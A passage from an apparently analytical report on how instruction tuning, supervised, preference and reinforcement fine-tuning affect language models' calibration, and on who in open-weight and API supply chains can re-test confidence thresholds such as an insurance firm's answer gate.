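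Zhu and colleagues also found that the choice of training data affects calibration. They compared Alpaca, a set of examples generated by an OpenAI model, with examples written by volunteers, using equal amounts of each. Full training on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. On MMLU, the model trained on the volunteers' examples was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass, but its calibration worsened in later passes. They suspect that the volunteers' more varied writing explains the difference, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

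Whether tuning appears to harm calibration can also depend on the metric. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and tuned models from six families on five sets of questions. In several cases ECE fell after tuning, for example for Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. In the same cases, static calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each option, including those the model didn't choose, rose or barely changed. When they also took confidence from the answer letters instead of the full text of each option, calibration worsened after tuning for every model on every task.

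Oh and Hwang treat this last combination as the stricter test and conclude that tuning does harm calibration. That is reasonable for a claim about all of a model's probabilities. But the insurance firm's gate uses only the confidence of the answer the model gives, so an improvement in ordinary ECE may be real for the firm even if it disappears under the stricter metric.

Changing the task can also reverse the result. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, tested 15 base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from 1 to 13 billion parameters. One set of about 420 general-knowledge questions came in multiple-choice and open-ended forms. Tuning worsened calibration across many measures on the multiple-choice form but improved some measures on the open-ended form. Accuracy on the open-ended questions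 fell after tuning, so better answers don't explain the improvement.

This exception warrants caution. Many of the measures that Moore and colleagues used start from entropy, which is the spread of probability over possible next tokens. Entropy rescaled to a score between 0 and 1 doesn't estimate the chance of being right, and it may move closer to accuracy partly because the two scales happen to line up. They also tried many measures, and some improvements are likely in any large set. The open-ended answers were only a few words long. Still, the result is a warning against applying the multiple-choice figures to a model that writes free text.

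Studies differ on which signal is better calibrated after tuning. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the stated probabilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4 were better calibrated than their token probabilities. In the 2026 tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the tuned models' stated percentages had much larger errors than their answer-letter probabilities. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the 2026 tests used other models and included percentages for wrong options as well as chosen answers. Neither finding supports a general rule about which signal stays calibrated after tuning.

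Agreement among repeated answers was also a weaker guide to correctness after chat tuning in one direct comparison. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 12 answers to each question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. When a wrong answer to a trivia question was paired with a right one, the wrong answer had the higher uncertainty 87.5% of the time for the base model and 79.2% for the chat model. This measures ranking, not calibration in the sense used here, but a gate needs both. When they spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of the question, the chat model recovered about half of the difference and the base model hardly changed. The chat model's apparent certainty seems to have depended partly on the exact wording of the question.

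Some of this loss may be reversible. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a quick experiment in which a single temperature adjustment, which spreads probability more evenly over the options, largely fixed an RLHF model that had looked very miscalibrated. The same setting worked on several tests, which suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. The paper also warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature adjustment can't repair. In later tests by Xiao and colleagues, the adjustment reduced the calibration error of a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B only from 0.195 to 0.113. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) names both reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning as threats to calibration. Current models use far more of both than the 2022 model did, so that model's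 result is weak evidence that temperature adjustment would fix them.

### Starting from a base checkpoint or a chat model

A third party that instruction-tunes an open base checkpoint should assume that the base model's calibration figures no longer apply. All six models in the 2026 comparison lost calibration at this step, and no developer has measured the new model. It is more likely to be overconfident than underconfident, at least in its answer-letter probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The size of the loss is much harder to predict, because the 13-point average comes from large developers' complete post-training, and a small supervised run may do less harm. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues are closer in scale to what a third party might do, and they suggest that LoRA, varied examples and fewer passes through the data can limit the loss. None of these replaces testing, since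 even the volunteers' examples improved calibration at first and then worsened it.

A third party that fine-tunes a chat model inherits any loss of calibration caused by the developer's post-training. Before-and-after comparisons should therefore use that chat model as the baseline. Using the base model instead would attribute errors that were already there to the third party's fine-tuning.

Further training of a chat model could move calibration in either direction. Xiao and colleagues' proposed fix, supervised fine-tuning of a finished model, improved calibration in all four cases. But they chose badly calibrated models, which had the most room to improve, and trained them on questions with one verified answer. The insurance firm's data instead trains the model to reproduce old letters from staff to customers. Some of those letters may be wrong, and most probably sound certain.

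## How a customer's own fine-tuning changes calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training damages a model's calibration, and a customer's fine-tuning then changes it again. In some experiments the fine-tuned model became far too confident, and in others its confidence came within a few points of its accuracy. The training data, the training method and the choice of test questions explain part of the difference, but not enough to predict how a particular fine-tune will affect calibration.

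### Twelve confidence scores before and after training

*Confident in a Confidence Score*, from April 2026, is the broadest test of ordinary SFT. It covers six open models, from the small and fairly old BART Base to Qwen 2.5 14B, and three tasks: translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage, and solving school mathematics problems. It computes twelve confidence scores for each output, based on token probabilities, differences among repeated answers, or both, for a total of 216 combinations of model, task and score.

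Translation quality is a matter of degree, so the researchers used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how well a score ranks good outputs above bad ones. A PRR of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. After SFT, PRR fell in 112 combinations and rose in 104, and 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises were statistically significant.

The even split between scores that improved and scores that got worse after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is partly a product of how the researchers counted. Some of the twelve scores rise when a model is more confident, while others, such as entropy, rise when it is less confident, and the main results seem to treat both kinds alike. Average token probability ranked outputs better after SFT in 13 of the 18 pairs of model and task. Average token entropy, which measures nearly the same thing in reverse, got worse in exactly those 13,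 by almost identical amounts. Anyone using entropy as a confidence signal would flip its sign first, which makes the two scores agree. SFT improved the ranking in 11 of 12 cases on translation and passage questions, but harmed it on mathematics for four of the six models.

So the direction of the change may be less random than the headline count suggests. But the paper's tables conflict on mathematics. In the main table, the PRR of average token probability falls by 0.26 to 0.47 for BART, Flan-T5 and Llama 3.1 8B. In an appendix table, it rises for all three, by 0.27 for Llama. The study is good evidence that SFT can greatly change how useful a score is, but weaker evidence on how often SFT helps or harms.

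Comparisons with the model before SFT are also hard to interpret, because some of these models were only continuing text, not attempting the task, so their confidence meant little. The researchers also compared each model after one epoch, or one pass through the training data, with the final version. PRR was lower at the end in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of those falls were significant. Much of the large change seems to have come in the first epoch, although with three training runs per setting, a moderate later change could easily have failed to reach significance. In a separate set of ten-epoch runs, PRR fell by up to 0.290 from one epoch to the next, so a fine-tuner who trains slightly longer may end up with a noticeably different confidence score.

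The study also followed individual outputs from the first epoch to the end of training. When Llama 3.1 8B answered passage questions, its token probability rose while the quality of the answer fell in 51% of cases, and the opposite happened in 12%. Flan-T5 went the other way on translation, with lower confidence and better quality in 80% of cases. (The paper reports that scores based on variation among repeated answers drift towards underconfidence, but this may be the sign problem again, since less variation means more confidence.)

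The mismatch may occur partly because token probability reflects, to some degree, how closely an output resembles the training data. The researchers found a small but significant link between the two on some datasets, including the passage questions and the mathematics problems. If the insurance firm's model behaves the same way, it will become more confident in answers that sound like the firm's old letters, whether or not those answers are right.

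The last experiment is closest to what a gate does. The researchers fine-tuned the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and checked whether each score could pick out the correct answers. The scores did this less well after SFT in 35 of 72 combinations of model and score. The sign problem affects this count too, so it is more useful to compare the scores with guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. For Qwen 2.5 14B, a right answer had a higher average token probability than a wrong one 69% of the time before SFT and 55% afterwards. Ten of the model's twelve scores moved closer to 50%. Across the four largest models, all 48 scores ended between 39% and 57%. A gate built on any of them would have been little better than accepting answers at random.

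Someone re-verifying a threshold can't use these results to check whether answers given at 80% confidence are still right 80% of the time, because PRR measures only ranking. The researchers also tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and none that customers tune through a company's API.

### Training on what the model already knows

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, looked in the training data for a cause of overconfidence. Before fine-tuning, they asked a model each training question several times and labelled the questions it answered correctly "known" and the rest "unknown". They then fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3 8B on six datasets of equal size, drawn from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The share of known questions ranged across the datasets from none to all, in steps of one fifth.

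The tuned model's ECE generally got worse as the dataset included more known questions, both on new OpenBookQA questions and on two other question sets. Even a dataset in which one fifth of the questions were known led to worse calibration than a dataset with none. The pattern also appeared in three other models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, in full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, and on medical questions with free-text answers.

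The training objective helps explain this. SFT penalises a model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the desired answer. At a probability of 0.90, the penalty is still 0.105, and raising the probability to 0.99 would cut it to 0.010. So training keeps raising confidence even when the model already gets the answer right. In the runs on known questions, accuracy on test questions levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept climbing until it averaged more than 85% for right and wrong answers alike. In the runs on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Confidence was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones in these runs. It was higher for the right answer in 85% of right-wrong pairs, compared with 77% after training on known questions.

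Real training sets contain both kinds. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B in the ordinary way on five public datasets, its ECE on new questions from the same sources ranged from 0.095 to 0.205. If all of this error was overconfidence, the tuned models' average confidence was between 96% and almost 100%, and their accuracy between 78% and 90%. In that case, an 80% confidence threshold would have stopped very few answers.

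The main comparisons are all between tuned models and include no figure for the chat model before tuning. They help explain why one fine-tune leaves a model more overconfident than another, but not whether either fine-tune made the original model's calibration worse.

Wang and colleagues found that removing a quarter of the examples the model already knew improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. They also cite earlier work in which training on new facts encouraged models to make things up, so a dataset of only unknown material has its own risks. They got better results by keeping all the data and adding a term to the training objective that discourages extreme confidence on known examples. In one version, this cut the expected calibration error on OpenBookQA from 0.112 to 0.025, with slightly higher accuracy.

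The insurance firm's letters probably contain much that a current chat model already knows, such as what an excess is or how to word an apology, as well as policy terms it has never seen. On this evidence, the familiar material would push the tuned model towards overconfidence. The firm could estimate how much of the material is familiar by first asking the original model its training questions, but it would still have to measure the effect on calibration.

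### Questions that the training data did not cover

A fine-tuned model may look well calibrated on the task it was trained for but be much less so on others. Wang and colleagues' model, tuned on OpenBookQA, had an ECE of 0.112 on new questions from that set, 0.184 on business questions and 0.234 on psychology questions. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) tuned models for a target task and then asked them for a percentage confidence on TruthfulQA. The Brier score generally got worse with every method, especially standard SFT. The paper's own method, which adjusts the learning rate according to the model's errors, limited the decline but still worsened the score by 9.1 points.

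This is easy to study across languages, because researchers can ask the same questions in each one. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on public sets of instructions written in widely used languages, then tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has the same multiple-choice questions in 42 languages. The table gives averages over all the languages for two of the training sets, OpenHermes and the Tulu 3 mixture.

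| Model | ECE, untuned | ECE, OpenHermes | ECE, Tulu 3 | Accuracy, untuned | Accuracy, OpenHermes | Accuracy, Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 | 33% | 37% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 | 35% | 37% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 43% | 44% | 44% |

Accuracy rose by one to five points, but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose in all six cases. The clearest example is Yoruba, which does not appear in the training data. The models became more confident in their Yoruba answers, but their accuracy did not change. A firm that tunes a model on English letters and also serves customers in other languages could have the same problem and not notice if it tests only in English.

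The second benchmark that Huang and colleagues used, MMLU-ProX, covers 29 languages and offers up to ten options per question. Average accuracy rose for all three models, in Gemma's case from 14% to as much as 25%, and Mistral's ECE improved from 0.150 to about 0.13. So tuning raises confidence without raising accuracy in some languages and tests, but not in all. Huang and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct answer slightly below 100%. For Gemma trained on OpenHermes, this reduced the ECE on GlobalMMLU from 0.317 to 0.044 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

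A June 2026 experiment with Arabic had a seemingly opposite result. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom, 2026) fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 reading questions in Arabic dialects, then tested them on 100 questions in each of six other languages. It measured the entropy of the probabilities each model gave to the four answer options. Entropy is 0 bits when a model puts all its probability on one option and 2 bits when it spreads its probability evenly.

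Tuning spread out the probabilities of several models that were already good at the task. Entropy rose most for Qwen3 4B, by 0.42 bits on average, while the probability it gave to the correct answer hardly changed. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, started out poor at the task. Its entropy fell by 0.34 bits, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 79%.

Haj Ahmed and colleagues describe the first kind of model as already calibrated and the tuning as interference. But they measured how concentrated the probabilities were, not whether they matched accuracy, and at least one of their results suggests that spreading them out may have helped. On the Amharic questions, tuning reduced the average gap between the probabilities of Qwen3 4B's top two options by 0.43. A drop that large means the untuned model gave its first choice an average probability of at least 57%. It was right 37% of the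 time, so it was overconfident by at least 20 points. Tuning probably brought its confidence closer to its accuracy, but the researchers would have to compute the ECE to be sure.

### Supervised, reinforcement and preference training

Customers can now choose among training methods, and the choice seems to affect calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026), a study done at Amazon, compared three methods on the chat version of Qwen3 4B. They were SFT, DPO (which trains on preference pairs) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. All three runs used the same examples from seven public benchmarks and lasted 1,600 steps.

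For the multiple-choice and classification tasks, the researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes". The last column of the table shows how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Version of Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | ECE | Right answer ranked above wrong |
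|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 78.2% | 0.163 | 80.6% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 87.9% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 80.9% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 78.5% |

SFT repaired most of the miscalibration. The paper's abstract says that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but that overstates the ECE results, which improved under both methods. Xie and colleagues attribute those improvements to higher accuracy. The tuned models still assigned almost full confidence to nearly every answer, but slightly more of their answers were correct.

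The effect on a gate is clearest on a set of common-sense questions. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. Before tuning, nine groups had an average confidence above 80%, and about 82% of their answers were right. After SFT, seven groups were above 80%, and about 94% of their answers were right. After GRPO, all ten groups were above 80%, so a gate set at 80% would have accepted almost all the answers, of which 80% were right.

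Their explanation rests on what each method rewards. Suppose there is a type of question on which answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model can't tell the two cases apart. If it gives A a probability of $p$, its average penalty under SFT is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = 0.7$, the calibrated value. If training instead gives one point for each right answer, the average reward is

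$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which is highest when $p = 1$. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model to give A every time. GRPO also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in this experiment it was very weak.

By this argument SFT should always calibrate a model, but Wang and colleagues measured overconfidence after SFT. Repeated training on the same examples may explain the difference. The calculation assumes a steady supply of fresh examples in their true proportions. When a model trains many times on a small dataset, each question always comes with the same answer, and the model can lower its penalty by moving its confidence in every answer toward 100%. Xie and colleagues' SFT run made at most about one and a half passes through 35,000 examples. Several of Wang and colleagues' datasets had only a few thousand examples, and one had 580. Nobody has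 tested this explanation directly, but it fits the harm from longer training that Zhu and colleagues reported in 2023.

The figure of 0.034 comes from favourable conditions. The researchers tested the model on the same seven tasks it had trained for, and the training data included examples of judging whether its own answers were correct. For mathematics and trivia, they trained the model on its own correct answers, not on answers from the original datasets. Training on the original mathematics solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%. The insurance firm plans to train on letters that staff wrote in their own style, which is closer to using the original solutions.

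Other successful repairs happened under similar conditions. Xiao and colleagues applied supervised training to preference-trained models, using questions with one correct letter. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports on small models trained to predict users' next "like" in data from Luxembourg. SFT brought the ECE down to 0.0056 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.0087 for the 3-billion one. Even then, the 8-billion model's average confidence was 78% when it was right and 66% when it was wrong, so its scores would separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. In both studies, the training examples had short answers that someone could check, and the test questions came from the same or similar sources. A firm whose training data and use meet these conditions has good reason to hope that SFT will help, but the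 evidence is much thinner for long free-text replies.

The evidence is thinner still for reinforcement fine-tuning by customers, such as the AWS service that trains a model against a rule the customer writes. The GRPO run resembles that service because its reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it was one run on one small model. The comparison of reward schemes on small Qwen and Gemma models, described earlier, suggests that a customer with a different rule could get a very different result. The DPO run is an even weaker guide to what customers would see, because the "rejected" answer in each training pair for mathematics and trivia was an empty reply, which is not much like a real preference between two letters.

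### Models tuned through commercial APIs

Few published tests cover models that customers have tuned through a commercial API, and none of the experiments described so far measured a closed model's ECE before and after ordinary fine-tuning. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest. It compared the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini before and after fine-tuning. But the training examples contained target confidence values, so the experiment tested whether the model could learn to state its confidence better. It doesn't show how confidence changes as a side effect when a customer trains a model on letters or product descriptions.

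The Arabic experiment used a commercial service, Tinker, which runs the training on the company's machines. It included DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters and is by far the largest model in any of these studies. However, all seven models were open-weight, and the experiment measured entropy, which does not show how well calibrated a model is.

There is no obvious reason why closed models should be immune to these changes. If a company offers the usual form of SFT, the training objective affects confidence in the same way as it does when customers train a model on their own computers. But leading closed models are much larger than most of the models in these experiments and have had far more reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect could be quite different. Customers of these services have a stronger reason to test than people who download a model, because they have less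 published evidence to rely on.

### Does the type or size of a fine-tune predict the change?

The obvious predictors of how much a fine-tune will change a model's calibration all do badly. A good predictor would let a rule exempt small or harmless fine-tunes from re-verification, which would save people a lot of work.

Fine-tuning on the OpenHermes dataset raised ECE on GlobalMMLU by 0.266 for Gemma, 0.048 for Llama and 0.012 for Mistral. Someone who saw only the Mistral result would have thought the dataset nearly harmless.

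In the Arabic experiment, how well a model did the task before fine-tuning was a better guide to the change in its entropy than its size was. Entropy rose by 0.42 bits for the 4-billion-parameter chat model and 0.02 bits for the 32-billion model, fell by 0.34 bits for the 120-billion model, and rose by 0.13 bits for the 671-billion model.

The evidence is mixed on whether LoRA harms calibration less than full fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues found less damage with LoRA. *HypeLoRA* (2026) compared the two methods on RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text, and found that LoRA gave better calibration on two of the tasks while full fine-tuning gave a lower ECE on two others. Better accuracy did not reliably come with better calibration.

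*Confident in a Confidence Score* varied the number of training examples from 100 to 2,000. The number made a significant difference to PRR in 31 of the 216 combinations, or in 13 when the researchers held the number of training steps constant. The number of examples therefore matters sometimes, but these results don't establish a safe minimum. Small datasets don't guarantee good calibration either. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, found miscalibration with every learning method they tried when examples were scarce. None of these studies tested whether computing power, which EU guidance uses as a threshold for some other duties, predicts a change in calibration.

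Fine-tuning can change a model's confidence even when it hardly changes accuracy. After the Arabic training, Qwen3 4B's average accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, but its probabilities spread out more than any other model's.

Many passes over familiar material will probably make a model overconfident, while one or two passes over a large set of questions with checked answers will probably improve its calibration on similar questions. Training for reward will tend to push its confidence towards 100%. These expectations help in planning a test because they suggest which errors to look for first, but they are too imprecise for setting a threshold. Even for supervised training on short, checkable answers, the best-studied kind of fine-tune, the ECE on the trained task ranged from under 0.006 to 0.205. The insurance firm could keep its gate at the low end of that range, but at the high end it would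 send out far more wrong answers than it planned for.

Even a fine-tuner who was sure that calibration had improved would need to test again, because a threshold set on the old model may not suit the new one. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up supporting documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the original Qwen3 4B triggered a search on 29% of questions. After SFT improved its calibration, the same threshold triggered a search on 58%, which would have doubled the workload if staff had handled those questions instead of a search engine.

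## Who has the access and information to re-test

To re-test a fine-tuned model, someone has to run it on questions from its intended use, record its confidence in each answer and count how many answers are right. The tester needs the fine-tuned model, a confidence signal and labelled examples (questions with known answers, or with answers that someone has marked). The tester also needs the original checkpoint to find out whether the fine-tuning caused a shortfall, and the threshold to judge a gate like the insurance firm's.

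The table shows who usually has each of these when the roles belong to separate organisations. The host in the API chain is the company whose servers run the training and the finished model. This company may also be the base developer.

| Needed for the test | Open weights: base developer | Open weights: fine-tuner | Open weights: deployer | API: host | API: fine-tuner | API: deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
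| Changed model | Only if published | Yes | If it gets the weights | Yes | Can run it, not download it | Through the product |
| Token probabilities | Only if the model is published | Yes | If it gets the weights | Yes | If the API returns them | If the vendor passes them on |
| Labelled examples from the intended use | No | Sometimes | Yes, or can make them | No | Sometimes | Yes, or can make them |
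| Original checkpoint | Yes | Yes | If it knows which one | Yes | Until the host retires it | Rarely |
| Threshold in use | No | Sometimes | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes |

The insurance firm both tunes and uses the model, so it can re-test in either chain if its staff grade enough answers. Re-testing is harder when one company tunes the model and another uses it. The vendor can run the model but may never learn which answers its customers found to be wrong, and the customers may not see a confidence value. Anyone who can send the model a prompt can ask it to state its confidence or check how often its repeated answers agree, but some products don't let customers send prompts.

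### Open-weight models

A fine-tuner who downloads an open-weight model can run the original and the changed version on the same machine, with the same questions and prompt, and read every token probability. They don't need anyone else's permission or software. But they may not know how the model will be used. Someone who trains a model on public insurance documents and uploads it can't know whether it will be used to answer customers, summarise claims or mark exam papers.

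The base developer is worse placed, because it may not know that the changed model exists. It can search for some changed models on Hugging Face, where uploaders can name a parent model in a "base_model" tag. *ModelTables* (2025) uses this tag to trace models made by fine-tuning, adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights), merging or compression. Such a search misses private copies and untagged uploads. It can also return far more models than a developer could test, and the developer would have the weights for each one but no labelled examples from its intended use.

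### What survives a chain of several steps

Several people may modify a model before a firm uses it. Suppose the insurance firm buys claims software instead of tuning its own model. The developer released a base model and then a chat version. A volunteer trained the chat version on insurance documents. Someone else merged the result with a model that writes good letters by averaging the two sets of weights. They then compressed the merged model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The vendor built the compressed model into its product. Each step after the chat version can change the model's probabilities, and the vendor may never have dealt with the people who made the changes.

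Many models have no model card, the obvious place to look for this history. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found about 1.2 million cards, covering 67% of the models on Hugging Face. Half of those cards had about 240 words or fewer, and a calibration claim with all the details in the earlier checklist could take up a good part of that.

Cards are even less reliable as a record of ancestry. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 models, using Llama 3 to read their cards. About 290,000 had no card, and roughly another 180,000 had a card with nothing useful about the model they came from. The remaining 330,000 cards often named only the root of the family. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining cards named the immediate parent. So at most about one model in five had a card that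 identified the checkpoint it was made from. The estimate is rough and dates from 2024, but the share of models with any card was almost the same a year later.

A re-test can show less when a parent model is missing. If the vendor knows only that its model descends from a particular Llama chat model, it can compare the two and measure the total change in calibration, but it can't tell whether the insurance training, the merge or the compression caused it. The vendor could still decide whether the product is good enough to sell, but it wouldn't know which step to undo.

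Some information passes reliably from a parent model to its changed versions. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that changed models kept on average 98.2% of their parents' configuration keys, the named entries in the file that sets out a model's structure and settings. They also kept 88.4% of the tags on the parent's page. These figures are high mostly because fine-tuning doesn't change a model's architecture. They don't show that anyone passed on test results, or that those results would still be correct.

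Some of the configuration keys that child models most often lost matter for calibration, including temperature, which sets how widely a model's answers vary. If the file no longer specifies a temperature, the software that runs the model may apply a different default. That changes how often repeated answers agree, even if the weights stay the same. For example, a model that gives the same answer eight times out of ten at a low temperature may give it only six times at a higher one. The study also found that a large part of reuse on Hugging Face consists of converting models to compact 4-bit or 8-bit formats, which a duty that applied only to "fine-tuning" would miss.

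Researchers have tried to recover a model's ancestry from its weights. The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model in the family is available and that each has exactly one parent. The merged model in the claims software has two parents, and its uncompressed version is unavailable if the person who merged it never uploaded that version. For commercial products, it will usually be easier for the vendor to keep a record of the model's ancestry and for the deployer to ask for it.

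### Where customers can still fine-tune through an API

OpenAI's customers have little time left to compare a tuned model with its original. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027, and their fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. A firm that tuned GPT-4.1 just before self-serve training closes on 6 January would have just over a week to use the tuned model. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four, and a firm that switches to it will need a new measurement for its threshold anyway.

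OpenAI is also withdrawing its testing tool, Evals, whose dashboard and API are scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's guide tells customers to set up evaluations before they fine-tune, and the company now directs them to another tool, Promptfoo. While it remains available, OpenAI's fine-tuning service saves a usable checkpoint from each of the last three epochs of a training job. Confidence scores can change noticeably from one epoch to the next, so a customer could test all three checkpoints and keep the best calibrated.

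Microsoft still offers fine-tuning on its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's *AI on Azure* (2026) lists supervised training, preference optimisation and reinforcement fine-tuning among the methods for supported models. In May, Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 available to approved customers (Microsoft, 2026). Customers can also tune open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B, and they can fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, so several rounds of fine-tuning can happen within a single account.

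On Azure, a tuned model can stay available longer than the original it was built from. Under the schedule Microsoft had published by June 2026, the ordinary version of GPT-4.1 would retire on 14 October 2026, but customers could keep running tuned versions until 14 October 2027. Existing customers could also keep training new ones until at least April 2027. For a year, a customer could therefore re-test its tuned model on Azure but not the original. It could run the original through OpenAI, but only until 14 January 2027. A customer that may want a before-and-after comparison would need to test the original while both models are available, and keep the answers and confidence values.

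The software company Tessl reported that Google still offered managed fine-tuning for Gemini, and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude, after OpenAI announced its withdrawal.

Some services fall between the two supply chains, including Tinker, the service for open-weight models that Haj Ahmed and colleagues used. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customers keep control of their data and write the training loop, the code that controls what happens at each step, while the company manages the processors and stores the checkpoints. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) announced a preview of a similar service. Because the customer's code controls when the model generates text, the customer could run a calibration test at every checkpoint. The original open-weight models also remain available for download, so a host can't retire the baseline.

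### Whether the service returns token probabilities

A customer who wants to use token probabilities has to check that the service returns them for the tuned model. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning doesn't cover whether it does. Even with ordinary models, a response can lack them. In *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that requests to a GPT-4.1 model intermittently returned no logprobs (the logarithms of the token probabilities). This is only one user's report, but a gate needs a rule for answers that arrive without a score, and sending them all to staff would be the safe choice.

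If the probabilities aren't available, the fine-tuner can ask the model to state its confidence or can compare repeated answers. Each method would need its own threshold. Before paying for the full training run, the fine-tuner can check what the service returns by tuning a trial model on a few examples and sending it one request.

### Hosts' automatic checks

Hosts already test customers' fine-tuned models, but for harmful content rather than calibration. OpenAI tests them in 13 safety categories. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks on Azure for tuned versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Before training, Microsoft scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and counts harmful responses in the same categories. If there are too many,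 the customer can't deploy the model. Customers can't change the pass marks, and Microsoft keeps only the result, "deployable or not deployable".

A host could add a calibration check to the existing machinery, since it can run both the original and the tuned model and read their token probabilities, even if its API doesn't return them to customers. The simplest check would give both models a fixed set of multiple-choice questions and report their calibration errors. It would need no data from the customer, and it would catch damage as large as OpenHermes did to Gemma's calibration in Huang and colleagues' experiment. But it wouldn't show whether an 80% threshold still works on insurance questions, and a model tuned to write letters might not give a usable answer to a multiple-choice question.

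A better check would use the customer's own examples. The host already receives training examples with the desired outputs, so it could set some aside, run the tuned model on them and compare its answers with those outputs. This would work fairly well for a model that sorts claims into twelve categories, because each example has one correct label. But many customers upload too little data for this check. If a customer uploaded 100 examples and the host set aside 20, the host couldn't tell moderate miscalibration from chance.

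This method wouldn't work for the insurance firm's letters. The desired output is a letter that an employee once wrote, and the model could give the right answer in different words or copy a mistake from the letter. Someone who knows the policies has to decide which replies are correct. The host doesn't have that person, and it doesn't know whether the questions answered in the old letters resemble the ones customers ask now.

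The host could ask the customer for the labels. Microsoft's newer testing tools already work roughly like this. Brady describes a preview feature that lets people annotate test sets and the records of what a system did. Microsoft's rubric evaluators, introduced in November 2026, use a language model to mark outputs against the customer's specifications and people's annotations. The host would mainly have to store a confidence value beside each mark and compute the error to turn such a test into a calibration test. The customer would still have to decide what counts as correct, and somebody would have to check the language model's marking against a person's.

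A calibration check would also be harder to grade as pass or fail than a safety check. Almost no customer wants a model that encourages self-harm, so one pass mark for that can serve everyone. How much calibration error a customer can accept depends on how it uses the confidence values, and many customers never look at them. A host could reasonably report calibration results to every customer, but it would have little basis for blocking a model over them.

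Whoever re-tests the model would also have to record more than whether it passed. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a dataset that had once passed the company's safety checks later failed with the same settings. The customer couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed something, and a reply mentioned an update to fix the problem. If a calibration result changed in this way, the customer would need the test version and the individual answers to find out why.

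### Licences and service terms

Open-weight licences leave testing to the user. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models and Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. It provides the work "as is", without warranties, and makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". Anyone who passes on modified files must include a prominent notice that they changed them, but the licence doesn't require them to describe the change or re-test the model.

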